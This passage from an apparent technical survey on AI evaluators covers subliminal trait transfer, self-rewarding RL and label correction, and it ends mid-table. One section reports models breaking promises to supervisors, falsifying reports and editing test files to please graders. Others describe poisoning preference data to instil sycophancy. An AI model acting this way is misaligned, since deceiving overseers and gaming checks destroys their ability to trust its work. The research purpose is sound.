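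The effect generally requires teacher and student to share a base model. To see why, suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has slightly different weights θ + d. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJd. The inner product of this direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative. A small step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. This guarantee doesn't hold when the student starts from unrelated weights.

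This argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and the teacher in the cat experiment differed from the student in its prompt, not its weights. In experiments with open models, the effect has been fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports it when training small add-on matrices (LoRA) but not when training all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its responses before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 percent when tested without a system prompt. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

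Preference labels can also transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student, which had no special instructions, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers then measured how much an instruction to love a certain animal changed the judge's log-probability for each sequence. The sequence with the largest increase became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer.

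After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. Swapping the labels put it 7.9 points below the control. These opposite shifts are good evidence that the labels carried the preference, since both models trained on the same text. Imitating only the preferred or only the rejected sequences produced a total difference of 1.2 points, compared with 13.3 for DPO. In some cases, a second round strengthened the effect.

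The results were less consistent across animals and were weakest for panda. The judge also differed from an ordinary evaluator, which would be asked which text is better. Magistrali and colleagues describe the signal as one bit per comparison, but choosing a best and a worst answer out of five can convey up to log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 bits.

Unlike the number sequences, preference data selected with a hidden prompt can transfer a trait to a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference pairs by how much the hidden prompt increases a teacher's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. With a prompt that encouraged sycophancy or misaligned behavior, the method selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, and DPO on those pairs increased the targeted trait.

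*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same selection method to public preference datasets, including Stack Exchange, with a prompt about loving owls. The individual pairs can look ordinary because the unwanted signal lies in which pairs remain after selection and which answers they favor.

Filtering labels by content can miss a signal they carry. Removing every pair that mentions cats would not have changed the number experiments, since no pair mentioned them. A reviewer reading the pairs one at a time would also have no reason to reject a label, because neither sequence in a pair is better. To find such a signal, a developer has to test the trained policy. For example, they could train one policy on the labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, then look for opposite changes in behavior.

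### How much each relation leaves

An evaluator shares the most errors with the policy when both have the same weights. It has the same knowledge and misconceptions, so it can correct the policy only when checking an answer is easier than writing it. Self-preference is less predictable because a model may overrate or underrate its own answers, so a developer has to measure it for each model.

In some tests, the leakage score was almost as high when the writer had learned from the judge (19 to 22 percent) as when both were the same model (24 percent). Related models also share more errors. In the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6 points.

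Leakage was lower, at 8.9 percent, for models from the same series, and lower still for models from different series of the same family. But these estimates come from one student model and two families of judges, so they are not reliable for other models.

An evaluator from a different company avoids direct self-preference, but it can still share many of the policy's errors. When two models from different companies both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. Having the same developer raised that rate by only 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than twice as much. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave identical answers on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the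 two models.

None of these figures measures the error correlation needed to judge agreement on preference pairs. The leaderboards measure mistakes on questions with one correct answer, while the leakage score measures a difference between two judges without showing which is right. Measuring the error correlation still requires trusted labels on the policy's own answers.

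## Keeping the evaluator separate from the policy

Even without trusted labels, a developer can measure coupling, the degree to which an answer's reward depends on the policy's own confidence in that answer. Coupling is complete under majority voting, because the policy's votes determine the reward, and absent when the reward comes from an answer key.

Separation is any difference between evaluator and policy that a developer introduces to keep their errors apart.

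| What differs | Example | What the two can still share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Two copies of one model, trained apart | Whatever the original model had learned |
| Training data | Two models trained on different halves of a dataset | Errors that occur in both halves |
| Model family | A judge from another developer | Misconceptions common in pretraining text |
| Time | A reward model frozen before the policy trains | Errors that the policy later learns to exploit |
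| Information seen | A judge that has the answer key | Errors in the key |

### Noise, coupling and over-reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, give formulas for a policy that writes several answers to each question and rewards them itself. Write r for the reward used in training, r* for the reward from the answer key (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and r̃ for the reward that the policy's own votes would give. Over the answers to one question,

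noise = average of |r − r*|

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r̃|

over-reward = average of max(r − r*, 0)

under-reward = average of max(r* − r, 0)

Noise is the sum of over-reward and under-reward.

Suppose the right answer is 12, and in ten attempts the policy answers 15 six times, 12 three times and 9 once. Majority voting gives each answer of 15 a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Over-reward is 0.6, under-reward is 0.3, noise is 0.9 and coupling is 1. A softer rule that rewards each answer with its share of the votes reduces noise to 0.58, but coupling is still 1 because the votes determine every reward. With the answer key, noise is 0 and coupling is 0.1, since the key and the vote agree only on the answer of 9, both giving it 0.

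On a question the policy gets right nine times out of ten, the answer key and the majority vote give identical rewards, so coupling is 1 for both. High coupling is harmful only when the majority is wrong, so Tan and colleagues also report it separately for questions where the majority is right and where it is wrong.

Their measure of skew compares under-reward with over-reward. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be misjudged, the expected ratio of under-reward to over-reward would be a/(1 − a), where a is the policy's accuracy. Skew is the actual ratio minus the expected ratio, and a negative value means too much over-reward. The formula can mislead on a single question. In the example, the actual ratio is 0.5 and the expected ratio is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the skew is slightly positive even though six wrong answers received full reward. When this question is pooled with the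 one that the policy gets right nine times out of ten, accuracy is 0.6, the expected ratio is 1.5 and the skew is −1.

### Which errors do the most harm

To vary these quantities one at a time, Tan and colleagues generated 375,000 arithmetic problems, each with one to three operations on numbers of two to six digits. Because the problems were new, the model could not have memorized the answers in pretraining. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on altered rewards from the answer key. They used random flips to set the amount of noise and uneven flips to set the skew, and in a final step they tied the rewards to the policy's current votes.

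More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. For the same amount of noise, accuracy was higher when more of the errors were under-rewards. An under-reward only weakens the push toward a right answer, whereas an over-reward pushes the policy toward a wrong one. Egashira and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with faulty answer checkers.

Coupling the evaluator to the policy improved learning where the majority was right and reinforced the mistake where the majority was wrong. At the same noise level, errors that depended on the policy's own answers did substantially more harm than errors that didn't.

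Tan and colleagues also ran ordinary majority voting on these problems and used the answer key to correct some of its reward errors during training.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6 |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4 |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1 |
| All over-rewards | 96.0 |
| All under-rewards | 74.8 |

When all over-rewards were corrected, the policy reached 96.0 percent without ever receiving a reward for a right answer that its majority had missed. Majority voting makes errors only on questions where the majority is wrong. Correcting every over-reward on such a question leaves all its answers with a reward of 0, so the policy isn't trained to prefer any of them. To reach 96.0 percent this way, a developer would need to know which majorities were wrong, but not the right answers.

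### Pooling the votes of several policies

Tan and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), trains two or more copies of a model, each with its own weights, on different shares of the questions. All the copies answer every question, and their pooled votes set the rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 12. One copy answers 15 in six of eight attempts and 12 in the other two, while a second copy answers 12 seven times and 15 once. The first copy alone would have rewarded its own mistake, but the pooled vote favors 12 by nine to seven.

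RLER also moves between all-or-nothing rewards and vote shares based on the group's confidence, and it trains on fewer of the majority's answers when confidence is low. At the end, it merges the copies into one model, so running the result takes no more compute than running a single policy.

The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics competition benchmarks and of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic problems. RLER used two copies for the 7B model and four for the smaller one.

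| Training | Competitions (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.7 | 41.5 |
| Policy as prompted judge | 13.4 | 48.3 |
| Majority voting | 33.0 | 57.4 |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3 | 60.4 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 71.5 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 93.2 |

On the competition problems, RLER was 2.2 percentage points better than the best earlier method (6.2 percent in relative terms) and 1.4 points worse than training on true answers (3.6 percent). It achieved 89 percent of the improvement from true answers on these problems, but only 58 percent on arithmetic, where training on true answers brought a much larger improvement.

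Pooling supplied most of RLER's advantage on arithmetic. Majority voting with pooled votes and no other changes reached 67.6 percent, and the rest of the method added 3.9 points. Lower coupling was not enough by itself to improve accuracy. On arithmetic, rewards from the policy acting as a prompted judge had less coupling overall than majority voting but led to lower accuracy. On the competitions, training on these rewards left the policy worse than it was before training.

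All the self-rewarding methods also narrowed the range of problems the policy could solve. Before training, the policy solved 54.8 percent of the competition problems in at least one of eight attempts. This share fell to 52.8 percent with RLER and 47.1 percent with majority voting, while training on true answers raised it slightly to 55.5 percent.

### When answers cannot be checked

Preference data often covers responses with no answer key, such as essays or advice. A developer could still estimate coupling as the share of pairs where the evaluator's label matches the ranking from the policy's own implicit reward. But the developer couldn't measure noise or over-reward, or tell whether the coupling was harmless or reinforced mistakes.

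Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Numbers are easy to match, but two good essays can have almost nothing in common. Tan and colleagues did train on questions from many subjects beyond mathematics, using a language model to compare answers. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, RLER scored 55.1 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for the best earlier method and 56.4 percent for training on true answers. These questions still had definite answers, and RLER's lead shrank to 0.3 points.

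Whether pooling votes from copies of a model corrects an error depends mostly on the type of error. Pooling can correct arithmetic slips that differ between copies, but not a preference for long answers that all the copies inherited.

### A separate evaluator that still failed

An evaluator can mislead the policy even when the two differ in weights, model family and training data. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small models to imitate unreliable human supervisors. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on correct solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had it write solutions to other problems in the set. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on those flawed solutions. A second version of Gemma compared Mistral's answers, and its choices became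 the labels for DPO.

Mistral became more accurate than the solutions it had learned from, but DPO did not add to that gain. Ye and colleagues also tried versions of DPO designed for noisy labels, including cDPO, which softens every label, and rDPO, which corrects for a known rate of random label flips, much like the loss by Natarajan and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Round 4 (%) |
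| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| DPO with split data | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Softening the labels slowed the decline, but correcting for random flips did not help. Ye and colleagues point out that the theory behind these losses assumes random flips, whereas a small model's errors are systematic because they come from failures of reasoning.

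The judge was also less separate than it appears. The model that compared the answers and the model that wrote the flawed solutions had the same base weights and were trained on the same half of the data. Mistral had probably learned some of the judge's mistakes before DPO began.

DPO also had a problem with the strength of the KL penalty. A weaker penalty gave better results when true answers decided the comparisons, but when Gemma decided them, a weak penalty led to over-optimization and only a narrow range of strong penalties brought any improvement. But a strong penalty keeps the policy from moving far enough to unlearn the errors in its original training data.

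Iterative label refinement (ILR) uses the same judge to improve the training data instead. Ye and colleagues split the solutions into two halves and trained a model on each. Each model then wrote new solutions to the problems in the half it had not seen. New solutions that the judge preferred replaced the old ones, up to 15 percent of the dataset per round. They then retrained from the base model on the updated solutions.

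The split helps because a model trained on a flawed solution may repeat the flaw when it is given the same problem again. A model that wasn't trained on that solution is more likely to write a different one, so the judge can choose between solutions that differ.

Splitting the data barely helped DPO, where the judge's labels limit performance. In that version, two models trained on separate halves wrote the answers, but the same judge still ranked them and the policy still started from its old weights, so errors the judge missed stayed in the policy for the next round. ILR discards the old weights each round, so an error survives only if it remains in the solutions. Ye and colleagues tested adding the split to DPO but not removing it from ILR, so their experiments don't isolate how much it contributes to ILR.

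ILR still needs the judge, since replacing solutions with new ones without any comparison made performance worse on every task. ILR also improved the model more than DPO did in a smaller study where people had one or two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute for each comparison.

These experiments also come closest to testing an evaluator that is separated from the policy by the information it sees. DPO failed to improve the model with Gemma's labels, but improved the same model when the judge could consult the true answers. However, access to the true answers also removes the judge's errors, so this result doesn't show how much a less accurate source of outside information would help.

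### Polling judges from different families

Leakage between related models suggests that a group of judges should come from different families. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests a way for judges to train one another. Its method, Genii, has Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B each write five answers to a prompt. It uses text embeddings to score each answer by how similar its meaning is to the other models' answers, rather than having the models vote. The most and least similar answers form a preference pair, and all three models train on it with DPO.

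Liu and colleagues measured harmful self-preference on factual questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the judge still chose its own answer.

| Judge | Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | None | 32.4 | 40.6 | 46.4 |
| Gemma | Alone | 36.9 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
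| Gemma | With the other two | 28.9 | 34.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen | None | 63.5 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen | Alone | 53.0 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen | With the other two | 52.1 | 50.4 | 49.2 |

Gemma's self-preference grew when it trained alone and shrank when it trained with the other models. Qwen improved almost as much alone as with the group on two of the three question sets. But its general accuracy as a judge, measured on PreferenceBench, was 82.4 percent before training, 72.4 percent after training alone and 85.3 percent after training with the group. Llama's accuracy on the same test, however, fell from 71.1 to 66.2 percent after group training.

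Models from one family could also reduce each other's bias. When three sizes of Qwen2.5 trained together, the 7-billion-parameter model chose its own wrong answers in 30 to 41 percent of cases and improved more than it had in the mixed group. The 14-billion-parameter model improved on two question sets, but its self-preference on TriviaQA rose from 21.4 to 31.1 percent.

The answers in these tests came from the models before training, so each trained judge was comparing answers from its own earlier version with those of other models. Liu and colleagues also tested only how well the models judged, and did not test a policy trained against the polled judges. Like co-training, polling may use up the diversity it relies on, because all the models train toward the same consensus.

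### Why separation fades during training

A policy can come to depend on an evaluator's errors even if the two share no errors at first. Suppose 60 percent of a policy's answers are good and 40 percent are bad. A frozen evaluator approves every good answer and rejects 90 percent of the bad ones. It also approves the remaining bad answers, perhaps because they contain a convincing but false citation, and these make up 4 percent of all answers.

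Now suppose that approval earns a reward of 1, rejection earns 0, and β is about 0.26, so that training multiplies the odds of an approved answer by 50. The share of good answers rises to 93 percent. But most of the remaining bad answers are the kind the evaluator misses, so it now detects only 15 percent of them, even though its weights have not changed.

If the evaluator gives the false citations a reward of 1.5, training favors them over good answers, and they grow from 4 to 32 percent of the policy's output. Good answers make up only 67 percent. In both cases, coupling rises because the policy becomes most confident in the answers the evaluator rewards.

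Diversity within a group of policies can fade too. In Tan and colleagues' RLER experiment on competition problems, the pooled vote was 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy at the start, when the copies were identical. This gap rose to 4.9 points after 40 percent of training, then fell to 2.1 by the end. Some of that decline may have occurred because the policies improved, leaving fewer mistakes for a vote to fix.

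A policy might also learn to aim for whatever it believes the evaluator rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

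Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by using a certain editing tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Point in the training run | Believes the grader rewards completion (%) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never showed a model acting on it. The late version nevertheless followed the grader in both conditions, so its honesty depended mainly on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results.

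Højmark and colleagues also implanted beliefs about harmless programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the documents set it against users, the company's leadership or European law. The trend was mixed on some individual tests. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which suggests that training increased the models' attention to the grader in particular rather than their responsiveness to documents in general.

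An experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, supports the same conclusion. Redwood Research had trained a version that learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. Changing this version's beliefs about the grader's preferred style shifted its behavior by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar experiment with Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller increase, from 2 to 15 points.

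The evidence on how this develops during training comes from one run of one model, and the experiments measured responses to implanted beliefs, not an evaluator's actual errors. Even so, they suggest that replacing the evaluator has limits. An evaluator from another model family may not share the old one's blind spots, but a policy trained to satisfy its evaluator could adapt once it learned what the new one rewards.

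### Frozen and updated evaluators

Freezing the evaluator keeps the policy's mistakes out of the evaluator's training data, but it also prevents the evaluator from learning about the new kinds of answers the policy begins to write. In the quality-and-length example, a change in the policy alone raised the evaluator's error rate from 14.8 to 35.2 percent. Updating the evaluator could help if the new labels correct its errors.

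*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt to train the evaluator within a self-judging loop. The loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* did not directly train the policy to grade. Meta-Rewarding adds a step in which the same model compares its own judgments and learns from the ones it prefers. Applied to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method made the model's judgments agree more closely with those of people and GPT-4. Training on AI feedback tended to make answers much longer, so the developers had to add a separate length control, which addressed only a bias they already knew about.

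In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update a separate reward model while the policy trains. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score for a prompt. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. SAVE labels answers that score above the prediction as good and those below it as bad, and trains the reward model to push the two groups further apart. At first, SAVE ignores answers within about 1.1 points of the prediction, but this margin shrinks to zero by halfway through training.

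The reward model in this loop trains on its own pseudo-labels, with no outside labels. The table shows its average accuracy on six reward model tests, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

| Training of the reward model | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4 |
| Best answer against worst | 76.1 |
| Dividing line at the group's average score | 68.6 |
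| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |

Using answers from an improving policy instead of a frozen one added 0.8 points. With a weaker policy, Qwen2.5-3B, the gain was only 0.3 points. These results support using fresh answers, but the gains are small compared with the 7.4-point loss from using the group's average as the dividing line.

That loss shows how easily a reward model can get worse by training on its own scores. Unless all the scores are equal, some answers must score below the group's average, so using that average as the cutoff produces "bad" examples even when every answer is good. Pairing the best answer with the worst has the same weakness. In one case, the policy named the topic of a passage as "Color cinematography" in one answer and "Color motion-picture photography" in another. Both were right, but they scored 7.47 and 7.72, so this kind of training would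 have taught the reward model that the first was worse. SAVE counted both as good because they scored above 5.38, the average it had predicted for the prompt.

SAVE's protection may depend on its prediction being imprecise. The second output learns to predict the group's average score, and if it did so perfectly, SAVE would divide the answers almost exactly as the failed version does. The prediction also reflects other prompts, which probably helps because it lets a whole group of answers count as good.

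Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that training the policy exposes the reward model's errors and so produces useful examples. They assume that each policy update increases the reward model's squared error on the policy's answers, but they don't show that the reward model's own labels on those answers are right. The six benchmarks don't show this either, because they use fixed sets of answers.

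Policies benefited from the updated reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-4B's length-controlled win rate was 51.7 percent after training with the original reward model and 53.3 percent when SAVE updated the reward model during training. Training a new policy from the start with the frozen final reward model gave the best result, 54.2 percent. The weaker policy's win rates rose in the same order, from 16.3 to 17.9 to 20.2 percent. A developer can therefore update the evaluator between training runs and freeze it during each one, so that every new policy starts without having adapted to it.

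## Human labels as an outside check

Human labels can show how often an evaluator is wrong about the current policy's answers, as long as they are more trustworthy than the evaluator's own labels. Freezing the evaluator or updating it on its own scores does not show this. Human labels cost too much to replace pseudo-labels altogether, but a few hundred are enough to estimate a systematic error, and the developer can then correct for it across a much larger pool of pairs.

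### Correcting an average

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe a general method for this. The evaluator labels a large pool of N items and also a small set of n items that people have labeled. Writing f for its labels and Y for the human ones,

corrected average = average of f over the N items − average of (f − Y) over the n items

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new policy's answers beat the old policy's. The evaluator prefers the new policy in 62 percent of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, which people also label, the evaluator prefers the new policy 60 percent of the time, but people prefer it only 51 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore overrates the new policy by about 9 points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53 percent.

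This estimate is right on average whatever errors the evaluator makes, because the same errors appear in both terms and cancel. A poor evaluator only makes the result less precise. The 95 percent margin is

1.96 · √( variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N )

If the evaluator and the human labelers disagree on 20 percent of the 400 pairs, the margin is 4.4 points. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 51 percent with a margin of 4.9 points, so the 10,000 pseudo-labels reduce the margin by only about half a point. The first term accounts for most of the remaining margin, and only more human labels or a better evaluator can shrink it.

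*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that moves the estimate between the human-only average and the fully corrected one. The best weight on the corrected average here is about 0.6, which gives 52.2 percent with a margin of 3.9 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 620 labels instead of 400.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on scientific data. The method needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, and 764 labels instead of 900 for a question about gene expression. In every application, treating the predictions as true gave a confidence interval that missed the right value.

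The method requires the human-labeled items to come from the same distribution as the rest. It also requires the evaluator's predictions to be independent of the human labels used to check it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasizes. A reward model trained on those 400 comparisons might get 95 percent of them right but only 75 percent of new ones, so the correction would be far too small. PerSPL's calibration curve has this weakness. For developers who need the same labels for training and checking, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes training several predictors, each on all but one part of the labels, and checking each on the part left out. This gave more precise results than permanently setting some labels aside for training.

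A developer might instead try to remove a suspected bias without trusted labels, for example by subtracting the effect of length from the scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this backfires when longer answers really are better. On SummEval, where human scores for summaries rise with length, the adjustment made it harder to find the best summaries. It helped on LLMBar, where length was misleading. The developer needs trusted labels to tell which of these cases applies.

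### A limit on how many human labels an evaluator can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how far any such correction could go in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They consider yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct or wins its comparison. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the trusted ones. They prove that, even with unlimited pseudo-labels, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth at most

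1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example above, ρ² is 0.37 and the limit is about 1.6. In an even contest where the judge errs equally in both directions, the limit is 1.6 for a judge that agrees with people 80 percent of the time, 2.8 at 90 percent and 5.3 at 95 percent.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges. If the judge agrees with the trusted scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, ρ² can't exceed one half. Using the judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

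For example, suppose a policy answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, and its ten mistakes are all rejections of correct answers. Only half of the 20 rejected answers are then wrong, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a limit of 1.8. The limit approaches 2 as both accuracies approach 100 percent, but never exceeds it, because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the policy.

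The theorem assumes that the developer picks items for human labeling uniformly at random and uses an unbiased method. Its limit matters less where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that wins only about half its comparisons, because a useful judge's agreement rate will be higher than that, but the formula with ρ still applies.

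In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, the saving in labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Treating MMLU's 57 subjects separately barely helped. When Claude judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded a factor of two in only six subjects.

A judge weaker than the policies it scores can rank them in the wrong order if its labels aren't corrected. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Policy A gets those 80 and 5 more, and policy B gets those 80 and 10 more. B is better, but it scores 90 against the judge's answers while A scores 95, because every question that a policy gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as an error. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that was right only 60 percent of the time but made random errors, and it ranked real models almost perfectly.

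### Accepting some bias

Training requires a correction at every step, because each update depends on an average gradient over a batch of examples. PP-SSL, a method from 2025, carries the idea of prediction-powered inference over directly:

gradient = human-label gradient + λ · (pseudo-label gradient on unlabeled pairs − pseudo-label gradient on human-labeled pairs)

The term in parentheses averages to zero, so the result is unbiased for any λ. But Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *ABC-Align* that its variance can't fall below S/n, however many pseudo-labels there are. Here n is the number of human labels and

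S = σ² − C²/σ_f²

where σ² is the variance of the gradient from a single human label, σ_f² is the same for a pseudo-label, and C is their covariance on the same pair. S is the part of the variation in the human-label gradients that the pseudo-labels can't predict. Because an unbiased method always gives the human-label gradient full weight, this part always remains.

ABC-Align reduces that weight to a and lets pseudo-labels make up the difference. Let B be the evaluator's bias, measured as the distance between the average gradient from its labels and the average gradient from human labels. With unlimited pseudo-labels, the expected squared error of the gradient is

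(1 − a)² · B² + a² · S/n

The first term is the bias that the method accepts and the second is the remaining variance. The sum is smallest at

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

The table works this out for S = 1. Errors are multiplied by 10,000.

| B | n | Best weight a | Error, unbiased correction | Error, pseudo-labels only | Error at the best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
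| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

The formula gives a biased evaluator almost no weight when there are many human labels. If there are few human labels and the evaluator is good, the evaluator gets almost all the weight, and the error is a hundredth of the lowest error an unbiased method could achieve.

However, nobody knows B. If individual gradients differ with a variance of about 1, estimating B from 100 human labels gives a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to tell the first row from the third. ABC-Align therefore adjusts the weights gradually over many training steps. The formula also treats bias and variance as equally harmful within a step. Over many steps, noise from fresh samples partly cancels, but bias pushes the model in the same direction each time. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that gradually removes the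 bias. Their analysis assumes new human labels at every step, but a developer with a few hundred would have to reuse them.

### ABC-Align in practice

Frankel and colleagues trained the scoring layer of a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. They kept 1 to 10 percent of a dataset's labels as trusted labels and randomly flipped 5 to 20 percent of the rest to imitate an imperfect evaluator. With 1 percent trusted labels and 20 percent flips, ABC-Align reached 77 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for PP-SSL and 64 percent for the trusted labels alone. However, it reached only about 68 percent in another test with more trusted labels and fewer flips, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

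Random flips are easy to handle because they average out. A smaller experiment used real reward models as evaluators, and their errors correlated with features such as length and formatting. All figures are percentages, and "simple mixing" means pooling both kinds of labels without correction.

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | Human labels only | Simple mixing | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
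| Llama 3.2 1B | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2 Large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

ABC-Align did best with every evaluator, including the one in the last row, whose scoring layer was untrained. An untrained layer has no information about preferences, so the theory predicts no improvement over the human labels, yet accuracy rose by 5 points. Perhaps its labels kept the model from overfitting the small human set. If so, some of the gain in the other rows may also come from reduced overfitting rather than from better use of what the evaluator had learned.

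Frankel and colleagues used DPO to train all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, with 10 percent of the labels flipped at random. With 5 percent of the labels trusted, the policy's implicit reward ranked 72 percent of held-out pairs correctly under ABC-Align, 69 percent under PP-SSL, 67 percent with simple mixing and 64 percent with the trusted labels alone. With 30 percent trusted, the figures were 75, 72, 70 and 68 percent. A language model made UltraFeedback's original labels, so this experiment does not test correction toward human judgment.

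Another experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. On school mathematics problems, an exact answer check supplied trusted rewards for some prompts, and a reward model scored answers to the rest. Accuracy was 72.1 percent with 5 percent of prompts checked and 75.2 percent with 30 percent checked, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than PP-SSL.

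### Which labels to buy

A random sample is best for measuring an evaluator, but other samples may help training more. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using mathematics and logic problems with majority votes as pseudo-labels. Training on the votes alone helped at first, then collapsed as the votes became less accurate. Training stayed stable when the researchers excluded the wrong pseudo-labels, which suggests they were the main cause of the collapse.

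Wang and colleagues then asked which wrong labels were most worth correcting. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. They measured the value of a correction by the distance between the advantages under the pseudo-label and those under the true label.

Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result. If none of the other three is right, the distance is 2.8, because the correction only stops the policy from learning the wrong answer. If one of the three is right, the distance is 4.9, and if all three are right, it is 5.7. The most valuable labels are for questions where the policy sometimes gives the right answer but more often gives the same wrong one.

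Correcting the labels with the largest distances greatly reduced the collapse but did not always prevent it. Correcting the same number of wrong labels chosen at random, or chosen because the votes were divided, still let training collapse.

A developer can't compute this distance before buying the label. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, therefore trains two small classifiers during the run. One predicts which majority votes are right, and the other predicts the distance for the rest. For the two larger models in the table below, CARE kept the pseudo-labels on the 25 percent of questions that seemed most reliable, bought true labels for 20 percent, and discarded the other 55 percent. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

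| Labels | Qwen3 1.7B (%) | Qwen3 4B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) |
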